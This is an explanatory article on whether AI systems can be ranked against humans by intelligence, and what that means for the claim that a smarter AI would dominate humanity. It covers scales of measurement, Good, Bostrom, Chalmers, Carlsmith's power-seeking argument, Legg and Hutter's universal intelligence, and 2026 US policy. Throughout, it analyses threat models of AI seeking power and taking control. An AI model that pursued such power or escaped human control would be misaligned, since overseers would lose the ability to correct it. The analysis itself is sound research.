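# Defining intelligence well enough to rank AI systems against humans

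## The claim that a more intelligent AI would dominate humanity

The domination claim is that an artificial intelligence (AI) system more intelligent than humans would end up controlling humanity, much as humans now control other animals. Versions of it long predate computers. In *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), the English writer Samuel Butler argued that machines would one day hold supremacy over humans, who would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. The mathematician Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 2026, the claim appears in senators' arguments and in warnings from people who run AI companies. Most discussions of the claim mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Superintelligence means an AI well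 beyond that level.

Anyone who claims that a more intelligent AI would dominate humanity assumes that humans and AI systems can be ranked by intelligence. Nobody needs a theory of measurement to see that a person is more intelligent than a hen, but the ranking is less clear for an AI that outperforms every human at one task and fails at the next. Some of the disagreement about the claim comes from people using "more intelligent" in different senses.

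### The argument in steps

In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans control other animals, and they do so because they are more intelligent.
2. In general, an agent that is sufficiently more intelligent than another can control it.
3. People could build an AI that exceeds human intelligence by a sufficient margin.
4. Such an AI could therefore control humanity.
5. Unless something about its aims prevented it, such an AI would take control.

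Short statements of the argument usually go straight from human control of animals to AI control of humans. They omit the general rule connecting the two, that enough extra intelligence enables control. That rule needs its own support, because the history of one species is weak evidence for a law about all agents. The argument also needs to show that an AI that could dominate humans would do so. A bodyguard could overpower the person he protects but ordinarily doesn't. What an AI would do depends on its goals, and an intelligence score provides little information about them.

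The argument also requires "intelligent" to mean the same thing throughout. Suppose humans came to control other animals through language, tools and the knowledge that groups pass down, and an AI scores above humans on written tests. The argument then works only if the tests measure what gave humans that control.

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea an influential form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until human intelligence was far behind. This argument concerns how far AI could surpass humans, and Good did not conclude from it that humans must lose control.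 He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Most later writers use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he applied the word to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". "Virtually all" allows for a few domains in which humans stay ahead, and someone still has to decide which domains are "of interest".

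Bostrom also compared humanity's position with that of gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on what people decide about forests, hunting and conservation than on gorillas themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019), calling it "the gorilla problem". He asked whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

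The gorilla comparison provides one real case in which the less intelligent side lost control of its future despite a physical advantage. It also shows that this can happen without hostility, since people wanted the land and timber where gorillas lived and did not set out to ruin them. One objection is that gorillas did not design humans and could not inspect them, choose their aims or switch them off, whereas AI developers can at least attempt all of this. Russell replies that designing a machine protects its designers only if they can specify the right aims, and he thinks the usual method of giving a machine a fixed objective to optimise will fail at that. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. So he treats the gorillas' position as a danger that people can avoid, and does not think domination follows from intelligence alone.

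### What kind of ranking the words call for

An ability profile lists an agent's scores, one for each kind of task, like a school report with a mark for each subject. It is difficult to judge from two such profiles which agent is ahead overall.

In a total order, any two agents can be ranked against each other. Height is a total order because, of any two people, either one is taller or they are equally tall. In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking. If one flat is cheaper and another is larger, neither is better overall until the buyer decides how much space is worth.

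Unless the scores are combined, ability profiles give only a partial order. Agent A ranks above agent B if A scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. If each is better at something, neither ranks above the other. In an invented example, a human expert scores 60 out of 100 for proving theorems, 70 for translating contracts and 80 for running a shop for a month, while an AI scores 95, 80 and 40, so they can't be ranked. Adding up the scores produces a total order and puts the AI ahead by 215 to 210. If the shop is counted twice, because keeping a business going seems closer to what matters in life, the human leads by 290 to 255. The ranking depends on the weights, and even adding the scores without weights treats a point for theorems as worth a point for shopkeeping.

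A ranking can also carry more or less information about distance. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), and three of his types matter for intelligence:

- An ordinal scale gives rank only. Finishing places in a race show who came in ahead of whom, and nothing about the gaps.
- An interval scale gives rank and meaningful differences. On the Celsius scale the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.
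- A ratio scale has a true zero, so multiples mean something as well. A four-kilogram bag weighs twice as much as a two-kilogram bag, in pounds as in kilograms.

As the Fahrenheit example illustrates, a statement about measurements is meaningful only if it stays true when someone converts the numbers to another scale that represents the same facts equally well.

Claiming that an AI is "smarter than us" requires only a ranking, not a measure of how much smarter it is. A partial order is enough if the AI scores at least as high as humans on every task and higher on some. If humans score higher on any task, someone has to combine the scores, which again means choosing weights. The speaker also has to specify who "us" refers to. An AI could beat the average adult at everything and still lose to a specialist in every field. Good's definition would exclude such an AI because it requires surpassing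 any person, however clever.

"Smarter than all of us together" compares the AI with a group, so humanity as a whole needs a place in the ranking. Rank is still enough to decide whether the AI is smarter, but the group's score is hard to find because intelligence does not add up as weight does. Two people with an IQ of 100 do not make one person with an IQ of 200. A thousand people who cannot follow a proof may be no better at it in a crowd, while a few thousand engineers can build an airliner that none of them could have designed alone. How much a group gains depends on the task and on how well its members divide the work. Researchers could give a team or a company the same task as an AI and score both, but they cannot do this with all of humanity, so anyone who makes that comparison is extrapolating.

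Calling an AI "a thousand times smarter" than a human makes sense only on a ratio scale, where zero means no intelligence. IQ has no such zero. Psychologists set the population average at 100 and count 15 points for each standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, and no human population is large enough to give that number a meaning.

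Chess ratings come closer, because differences between Elo ratings predict results. A lead of 400 points corresponds to expected odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 1,200 points to about a thousand to one. So "a thousand times better at chess" can have a definite meaning, as odds, but only for chess. A person who calls an AI a thousand times smarter may also mean that it works a thousand times faster. Speed can be measured on a ratio scale, but a system that reasons quickly can still reason badly.

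Good's "far surpass" and Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" describe the size of the gap between an AI and humans, so a ranking is not enough to apply them. They require an interval scale, or at least an agreed threshold for what counts as far, but not a scale on which one system can be called twice as intelligent as another.

### Why the question is practical in late 2026

Leading AI models now beat human experts at some tasks and fail at others, so people reach different verdicts from the same results. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it is AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California San Diego, had co-written a February commentary in *Nature* arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. He told Hindustan Times, in *Trump's safety accord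 says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, that superintelligence would mean exceeding leading human experts across almost all areas of thought. In February he estimated that it was about five years away; by September he thought it could arrive within a year, though only much broader testing could establish that it had. Senator Bernie Sanders is already arguing for a criminal statute, and one reason he gives is close to the domination claim. In an interview in Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), he warned of a system that "when it becomes smarter than human beings could act independently of human control".

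The US government uses the term "super intelligence" in its own sense. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary, single-page document according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes these commitments at length, and the quoted text does not define super intelligence. The commitments apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", the most advanced models of the day, whether or not those models surpass humans.

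An executive order that Trump signed the same day does define the term, but the definition doesn't require a system to surpass humans. The order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term for now means exactly what "artificial intelligence" means in existing federal law. That law covers, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set, which includes a program that recommends films. Trump said he made the change because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake, Hindustan Times reported. Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, called the change misleading because it blurs the line between today's chatbots and systems that would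 substantially exceed human abilities.

The order also gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a statutory definition. It left open whether the proposal would be public, and none appears to have been published by early December. Trump has continued to promote the term. In late November, he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Readers should therefore not take "super intelligence" in a federal document from this period as a finding about any system's abilities.

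The bill that Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar does compare AI with humans, but small differences in wording affect which systems it would cover. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines an AI as superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks. Most people call an AI that only matches humans AGI, and if Chen is right about current models, the ban might already cover some of them. The definition in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* is stricter, requiring the AI to exceed humans across most domains. Neither definition requires the AI to exceed humans "greatly", as Bostrom's does.

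Both versions also have an alternative test, under which an AI counts as superintelligent if it has the capabilities to disempower humanity, whatever its scores elsewhere. That test may make sense in legislation, since disempowerment is the harm the bill is meant to prevent. But it makes the claim that a superintelligence could control humans true by definition for any system that passes it, so the claim does not show that high general intelligence would bring that ability.

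*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that the bill had poor prospects when its sponsors announced it, but that Democrats will take over Congress in 2027. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three other proposals would have a new regulator evaluate advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Whoever designs those evaluations will have to decide what to measure and which human performance, if any, to compare it with.

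### An order for judging the claim

The claim that a more intelligent AI would dominate humanity depends first on how AI systems rank against humans, and then on whether intelligence leads to control. The ranking may not need to cover general intelligence, because an AI might gain control through a lead in a few abilities. If the claim does need a general ranking, it needs a definition of intelligence that can supply one, and evidence that someone has scored AI systems and humans fairly on the same scale. Until then, nobody can check the premise that an AI is more intelligent than humans. Persuasion is a good place to examine the link from intelligence to control, because researchers can run experiments on it. The link also raises the broader questions of whether higher intelligence has in fact brought power over others, and what no amount of intelligence could achieve.

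## Does the claim need a ranking of general intelligence?

An AI might gain control of humanity without being better than people at everything, so the domination claim may need less than a ranking of general intelligence. How much less depends on the version of the argument. Five are common, and an invented example with four abilities makes them easier to compare.

| | Mathematics | Planning | Persuasion | Physical work |
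|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| System A | 95 | 50 | 75 | 20 |
| System B | 97 | 75 | 80 | 85 |

If all four abilities count equally, the human averages 67.5 and System A averages 60. Someone who cares most about mathematics and persuasion might weight mathematics at 0.4, planning at 0.2, persuasion at 0.3 and physical work at 0.1. System A then leads 72.5 to 64. The result is especially sensitive to the weight given to physical work. If the other three abilities share the remaining weight equally, System A is ahead whenever physical work counts for less than a seventh of the total.

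System B scores higher than the human in every column, so it ranks higher under any weights. A claim that an AI is better than people at everything therefore needs no weighting.

"Better at virtually everything" is harder to assess. Suppose a fault cuts System B's score for physical work to 20 and leaves its other scores unchanged. Its average falls to 68, just above the human's. If the fault cuts planning to 20 instead, the average is 70.5. Either way, the system beats the human at three of the four abilities. The version that cannot plan has the higher average, but the version that cannot do physical work looks better placed to gain control, because it can get people to do that work. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online essay, illustrates this with an AI that is bad at turning a Rubik's Cube but can pay or persuade someone who is good at it. An AI that cannot plan would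 have more trouble getting someone to plan for it, since it would need some judgement to choose a planner and know what to ask for. Assessing the claim therefore requires knowing which ability is the exception and whether the AI can get it from someone else, as well as how many domains the AI leads in.

### Growth along a single scale

Good, in describing an ultraintelligent machine, and Bostrom, in describing superintelligence, both treat intelligence as a quantity that machines keep gaining. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out Good's reasoning as premises and a conclusion, using definitions that need different kinds of measurement. He defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. These two definitions need only a ranking. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at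 least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This compares two distances, so it needs an interval scale that includes a mouse, the most intelligent human and a machine.

Good's argument that machines can design better machines is meant to lead from AI+ to AI++. Its crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation improves on the last by 10%, 49 generations are enough to multiply the starting level by a hundred. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the level never rises more than about 21% above where it began. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad argues that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on growth assumptions they have not supported well enough.

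The choice of scale also affects what counts as fast growth. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. A rise from 100 to 10,000 is a hundredfold increase, but on a base-10 logarithmic scale it is a rise from 2 to 4. Chalmers responds by accepting only measures that agree well enough with people's intuitive sense of intelligence. This is reasonable up to a point, but people have little intuition about distances far above the human level, where the argument relies on it.

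*From AGI to ASI* (2026) places AGI, artificial superintelligence and a theoretical maximum on a single continuous scale, inspired by a formal score that averages an agent's performance across all computable tasks. Because the scale is continuous, the paper treats precise thresholds for AGI and superintelligence as unnecessary. This works for describing the general direction of progress. But the paper also defines superintelligence as superhuman ability "across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity", and an average over all computable tasks includes many that interest nobody. An agent could have a high average and still do worse than people at something they care about.

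### An ability that builds on itself

Chalmers did not want the argument to depend on the concept of intelligence. Some researchers deny that intelligence is a single property, and a measure that makes sense for humans might not extend to machines. So he restated the argument using two cognitive capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with even more. H is a capacity that people care about and that rises when G rises. Intelligence had both roles in the original argument, but G might instead be programming ability, for instance, and H some specific kind of reasoning.

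His formal version gives every system a positive number for G. A further number, G′, is the highest G among the systems that a given system could create. G is self-amplifying if two conditions hold:

1. For humans, G′ is greater than G. In other words, people can build something with more G than they have themselves.
2. In the line of systems that follows, if one system has more G than another, its G′ is greater by at least the same ratio.

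Let G be the length of the longest programming project a system can complete. As an invented example, say that humans can manage 10 days and can build an AI that manages 12, which is 1.2 times as long. By the second condition, that AI can build one that manages at least 1.2 times 12, or 14.4 days. The next AI can manage at least 17.28 days, and the 26th passes 1,000. The explosion follows from the two conditions without any mention of intelligence.

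H has to meet a weaker requirement, which Chalmers calls loose tracking. This means that for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. Loose tracking requires only that levels can be ranked. The proof for G uses ratios, so it is meaningful only on a scale where multiples make sense. Days of work provide such a scale, but for intelligence it is much less clear what quantity the ratios would compare.

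For the domination claim, H would be the capacity to take over the world. Chalmers lists this among the capacities people might care about, along with doing science, creating weapons, bringing about peace and being happy. He considers it a substantive question whether any of them increases with a self-amplifying capacity. He also warns that abilities that go together in humans may not do so in artificial systems, so a system that is superb at writing programs might remain hopeless at politics.

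He also points out two ways in which the argument can rest on weaker assumptions. The abilities need to go together only in some type of system that people could build, and G may correlate with the ability to create systems that have H, rather than with H itself. The second point matters for System A, which plans badly and ranks below the human when the weights are equal. If it is good enough at design to produce System B, its low rank is not very reassuring.

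Chalmers sees three ways the explosion might not happen. There may be no self-amplifying capacity of the right kind, nothing important may rise along with it, or something may stop people or machines from using the capacities they have. He thinks the third kind of obstacle is the most serious, and that a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention is more likely than a disaster or a shortage of resources. He concludes that certain capacities will grow enormously unless something prevents it. Whether the resulting systems would take control depends on what they value, a question he discusses separately.

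### Abilities that bring power

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021) gives another version that doesn't need an intelligence explosion. It concerns systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion and manipulation, and business, military and political strategy. A system has agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model represents reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

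This test needs only a threshold on each task. Nobody has to decide how much a point of persuasion is worth in points of engineering, and anyone applying the test can ignore abilities that bring no power. The threshold is high, though, because it is the score of the best human at that task. Suppose the best human mathematician would score 96 in the example and the best human persuader 85. System A, with 95 and 75, passes neither threshold. System B passes in mathematics with 97 but falls short in persuasion with 80, even though it beats the human in the table at everything and so ranks above that person under any weights.

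The phrase "some set" is vague. An AI that outdoes every human scientist still needs laboratories, which it might get by persuading people, by earning money, or not at all. How much power an ability brings also depends on what everyone else has. A world-class military strategist has less of an advantage if the other side has an equally good one, which could happen in a world with many advanced AI systems.

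Carlsmith includes planning and strategic awareness because he is worried about systems that seek power. Unlike an ordinary malfunction, a power-seeking AI would work against attempts to stop it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly divides the danger into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions and resources open to a system). It argues that removing any one of these would mitigate most of the risk of losing control. If so, even a perfect ranking of intelligence would not identify the dangerous systems, because it omits goal-directedness and affordances.

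A low-ranking system can also matter a great deal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system with fairly limited abilities can have large consequences if many people use it or if it has a critical operational role. *Trust and Cooperation* suggests that the threat is "super-power" rather than superintelligence, meaning that someone puts an AI well below human intelligence in charge of something that could destroy humanity. This danger is serious, but it differs somewhat from the one in the domination claim, which says that an AI could obtain power through its own abilities. A faulty missile-launch system could kill billions of people without controlling any of them, and it would have only the power that people gave it.

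Some arguments leave intelligence out of their premises. *AI Survival Stories* (2025) examines one with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. This argument avoids ranking intelligence, but an explanation of why AI systems would become so powerful will probably refer to their abilities.

*Defining dangerous AI* (2025), an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, tries to measure power more directly. It argues that the usual concept of AGI may be a poor guide to which systems are most dangerous, because it doesn't account for how other agents affect what an AI can do and which strategies it adopts. The same negotiator, for example, gets less from a skilled opponent than from a beginner. The article proposes a formal model of "power-intelligence", an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar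 environments that contain several agents. It also distinguishes relations between agents, including competition, dependence and complementarity. The article calls an AI dangerous if it combines high power-intelligence with relations that might give it an incentive to harm others. For example, an AI that depends on people to keep the power stations running has a reason to look after them, but it may not if it competes with them for the electricity.

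Influence over other agents is much closer to the domination claim than a mathematics score is. But a ranking by influence may still need weights, since one AI may have more influence in financial markets and another in elections, and someone has to choose the environments. Defining power-intelligence as the capacity to influence others also risks making the claim true by definition, as with the alternative test in the Sanders and Casar bill, because any agent with a great deal of it can then influence others. The factual questions are whether real AI systems will have a great deal of it, and whether the abilities that developers already measure can predict that.

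### Whether danger depends on a definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that critics ask too much of the word "intelligence". In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they note that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. They use "intelligence" as a label for whatever it is about human brains that explains this, along with particle accelerators, agriculture and novels. People can observe it but don't yet understand it well. They compare it with fire, which burns people whether or not they know the chemistry, and which people were lighting long before anyone understood combustion. Similarly, developers could build a dangerously intelligent machine without defining intelligence.

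Yudkowsky and Soares apply the label based on what a system can do, mainly how well it can predict and steer the world, regardless of what goes on inside it. If an AI did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists, it would transform the world even if people insisted that it wasn't truly intelligent. This argument needs only a coarse ordering, like the one we can make between chimpanzees and humans without an exam. They also discuss AI systems that outperform humans in all domains. This is System B's position, and ranking such a system above humans doesn't require weighting the domains.

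By contrast, Keith Adams (2026), who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is.* that no concept in mathematics, information theory or computer science corresponds to intelligence. He argues that nobody can therefore prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test whether a system has it, and that abbreviations such as AGI only make people's intuitions sound technical. He adds that people keep changing what they count as intelligence. Compilers, which translate code into instructions for a machine, once counted as AI, and in his view people stop calling a mental process intelligent once they can systematise and measure it. He concludes that fears of AI ending human life are at best not falsifiable enough to justify extreme measures, such as nationalising the industry or banning whole branches of computing research.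 He thinks anyone proposing such measures should offer something as rigorous as computational hardness theory, which studies how much computation problems require.

The fire analogy is a partial answer, because something can hurt us even if nobody can define it. But Adams is mostly asking what would justify drastic action in advance, and the analogy helps less with that question. The person in the forest already knows about the fire, whereas the domination claim is a forecast about machines that don't yet exist or whose abilities people haven't fully tested.

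Fire services can estimate the danger on a given day without knowing any chemistry, but they do have to measure things such as wind, humidity and how dry the vegetation is. Nobel Prizes are achievements that people can count only after the fact. Judging an AI in the same way would mean waiting to see what it achieved, which would be dangerous if it might take control. So a warning about a particular system needs some property that people can measure beforehand and that predicts the harm.

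CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, makes the stronger demand in its textbook that intelligence be defined, because it can't be measured without a definition. Without measurement, the textbook argues, there is no reliable way to track progress or identify risks. It compares talking about undefined intelligence to saying "it moved 5", which leaves the distance unknown. The comparison is good, but the demand is a little too strong if "definition" means a theory of what intelligence is. People used thermometers for well over a century before physicists had a satisfactory theory of temperature. They needed repeatable readings that helped them predict things, such as whether a pond would freeze. A test of persuasion or planning could be useful in the same way, even if philosophers still disagree about what intelligence is.

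Adams overstates his case in another respect, because formal definitions of intelligence exist, including the one behind *From AGI to ASI*. He could fairly answer that nobody can calculate that definition's score exactly or use it to certify a real machine. His objection is also much weaker against Carlsmith, whose thresholds concern particular tasks, than against someone who says, without offering a scale, that an AI will be far more intelligent than humans. Adams himself calls Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose views on AI he opposes, a lot smarter than almost everyone else, so he evidently accepts the ordinary, rough use of "intelligence" but objects to basing a ban on it.

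Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, makes a related complaint in *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025). He argues that the idea of AGI misleads policymakers, partly because it encourages them to assume that superior calculation would bring power over physical resources and institutions. Neuroscience News reports his conclusion that society shapes how far AI can go, and that policymakers' role depends on the particular application. A defender of Carlsmith's version could agree about looking at applications and add that the ones that bring power deserve the most attention. Mueller's point about institutions is harder to reconcile with that version, because banks, courts and armies decide what to connect an AI to and whose instructions to follow, and a test of ability does not measure those decisions. The defender could reply that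 society can shape an AI only while it keeps control of it, and that whether it would keep control is the point in dispute.

### Pinker and Aaronson on superintelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that general intelligence exists as something a machine could have more of. He debated this with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (June 2022). GPT-3, an early large language model, prompted the debate, but Pinker's argument against the concept doesn't depend on what GPT-3 could do.

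Pinker defines intelligence, roughly, as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. The intelligent thing to do therefore depends on both the goal and the environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expects better and better gadgets rather than an all-purpose superintelligence.

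On this view, agents have ability profiles and no automatic overall rank. That doesn't rule out System B, which is ahead on every ability in the profile. Pinker would say that nobody will build System B, but that is a prediction about engineering and doesn't follow from his definition.

He makes an exception for *g*, the statistical factor that psychologists extract from the tendency of people who do well on one part of an IQ test to do well on the others. He accepts that *g* is a meaningful variable, but compares it to horsepower, which doesn't explain how a car moves. His opponents can use the same comparison, because horsepower still ranks engines, and some versions of the domination claim need only a ranking. But *g* comes from patterns among human test-takers, and machines may not share those patterns.

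Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence. Instead, he gave the example of an AI that would say whatever Einstein would say, but think a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If the brain is a kind of computer, such an AI is possible in principle, because it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson then added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker, along with thousands of copies. He thought this was enough to call the AIs superintelligent, so whether superintelligence is possible would be a question for engineers rather than philosophers.

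Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". For example, Einstein thought that only a world government could prevent mankind's self-destruction, and Pinker didn't consider a machine superintelligent for producing such advice in seconds. He also doubted that speed would help science as much as Aaronson supposed. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster makes little difference, and faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments. Aaronson replied in a comment that his machine already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts among the possible theories before he sped it up. That seems to answer the point about searching but not the one about experiments, and Aaronson had already granted that his simulated Einstein would face an excruciating wait for results.

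The sped-up Einstein is at least as good as the original at every intellectual task and better wherever time matters, so people can rank the two without defining intelligence. That doesn't establish that the machine ranks above everyone else, as the world government shows. The extra geniuses are therefore important to Aaronson's case, because they supply abilities that Einstein lacked. Even with them, his example concerns only intellectual supremacy. He says that these AIs would still have limited ability to manipulate the physical world, and he leaves open whether they could stop humans from enjoying their lives, or would want to.

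### One word, two meanings

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the meaning of "intelligence" changes halfway through the standard argument for catastrophic risk from AI. They identify its first premise as the claim that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have the sole goal of making paperclips.

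Müller and Cannon think that the premise about losing control relies on general intelligence, the kind that lets humans ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goals an agent has. A machine with general intelligence might reconsider making paperclips, while one with only instrumental intelligence might continue, but then it is less clear that the second machine would surpass humans in every area. They say that if the argument uses one meaning of intelligence throughout, at least one of the premises is false.

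Defenders of the argument reply that considering a goal is different from being moved to give it up. A machine could understand every objection to filling the world with paperclips, discuss them better than any philosopher, and still carry on. If so, "intelligence" can mean general ability throughout the argument, including the ability to reason about goals. Pinker rejects the domination claim but agrees with the defenders on this point, since he holds that goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent and must come from outside the system. The reply shows that great intelligence and a terrible goal could go together, but not that they would in the machines people actually build.

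The charge mostly doesn't apply to Carlsmith's version, because it lists abilities, planning and strategic awareness separately and deals with a system's objectives in later premises. But this leaves more premises to defend.

Every version of the claim needs some argument from what an AI could do to what it would do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives formal reasons to expect agents with many different goals to favour having more power, but only one of its results addresses how much likelier they are to choose more power over less. It does not settle the most important case, in which an AI has only a limited chance of gaining power over humanity and would lose a lot if it failed. The table leaves that argument out and compares the versions on ability alone.

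| Version | Ordering needed | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Growth along one scale (Good, Bostrom) | A total order of humans and AI systems, with meaningful distances for "far surpass" | That one measure fits both humans and machines, and that the gains don't dwindle from one generation to the next |
| A self-amplifying ability (Chalmers) | A scale with meaningful multiples for the ability that builds its successor, and rank for the ability to take control | That the ability to take control rises with the self-amplifying one |
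| Abilities that bring power (Carlsmith) | A threshold on each task, set by the best humans | Which combination of tasks is enough, including against opponents who have advanced AI too |
| A label for something observed (Yudkowsky and Soares) | A coarse ranking in clear cases, or a lead in every domain | Which measurable property would identify a dangerous system beforehand |
| Power-intelligence (*Defining dangerous AI*) | A score for influence over a chosen class of environments | That the chosen environments resemble the real world, and that AI systems will score far above humans in them |

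## Choosing a definition of intelligence that can rank

System B, the invented AI that beats the human in every column of the earlier table, ranks above the human under any weights, but that ranking depends on the choice of those four columns. A definition of intelligence has to specify which tasks count, what counts as doing well at them and how to combine the results. Researchers have answered these questions very differently, and a model that ranks high under one definition can rank low under another.

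### An average over every computable task

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid picking tasks at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they wanted a definition that would apply to machines, humans and even dogs, and that would let people judge one program more or less intelligent than another. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version gives an agent π the score

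Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

An environment, μ, is anything the agent can interact with. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent acts again. Chess can be an environment, with a reward for winning, and so can a translation job, with a reward for accuracy. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment on a chosen "reference machine", a computer that can run any program. 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit, so simpler environments count for more. The Σ means adding up the weighted rewards for every computable environment, meaning every one that some program could simulate.

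This measure gives each agent a single number, so it can rank all agents without using human abilities as the standard. The weights are essential to the ranking. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, studied a finite version of the measure and found that all agents get the same score if all environments count equally. This happens because for every environment that rewards a choice, another punishes it, so each agent's successes and failures cancel out.

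But the weights depend on the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent a scores 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent b scores 0.3 and 0.8. On one machine the shortest descriptions of the environments are 1 bit and 3 bits long, so the weights are 0.5 and 0.125, and a wins by 0.475 to 0.25. On another machine the lengths are 3 and 1, so the same scores put b ahead by 0.4375 to 0.2125.

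Changing the machine alters every description length by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can run a translator for the other's programs. This bound is the usual defence, but a difference of ten bits can multiply a weight by 1,024. Hibbard showed that someone could design a machine on which a favourite environment has a one-bit program and every other program has to begin with thirty zeros. The favourite then contributes up to half a point to an agent's score, and all the other environments together contribute less than a billionth of a point.

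Reward in a single environment is a poor basis for ranking agents by intelligence. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) proved that for any agent in any environment, if neither involves chance, a second agent can earn exactly the same reward by playing the first agent's moves from a fixed list and ignoring everything it observes. The second agent is like a candidate who has memorised the answer letters for a multiple-choice exam and never reads the questions.

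Hutter himself later published some of the most damaging results, with Jan Leike, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the reference machine it is built around. AIXI behaves very badly with an unlucky choice of machine, and a simple program can score close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective unless something singles out a machine. Legg and Hutter had proposed using a simple one, which rules out contrived cases like the one with thirty zeros, but different simple machines can still rank close competitors differently.

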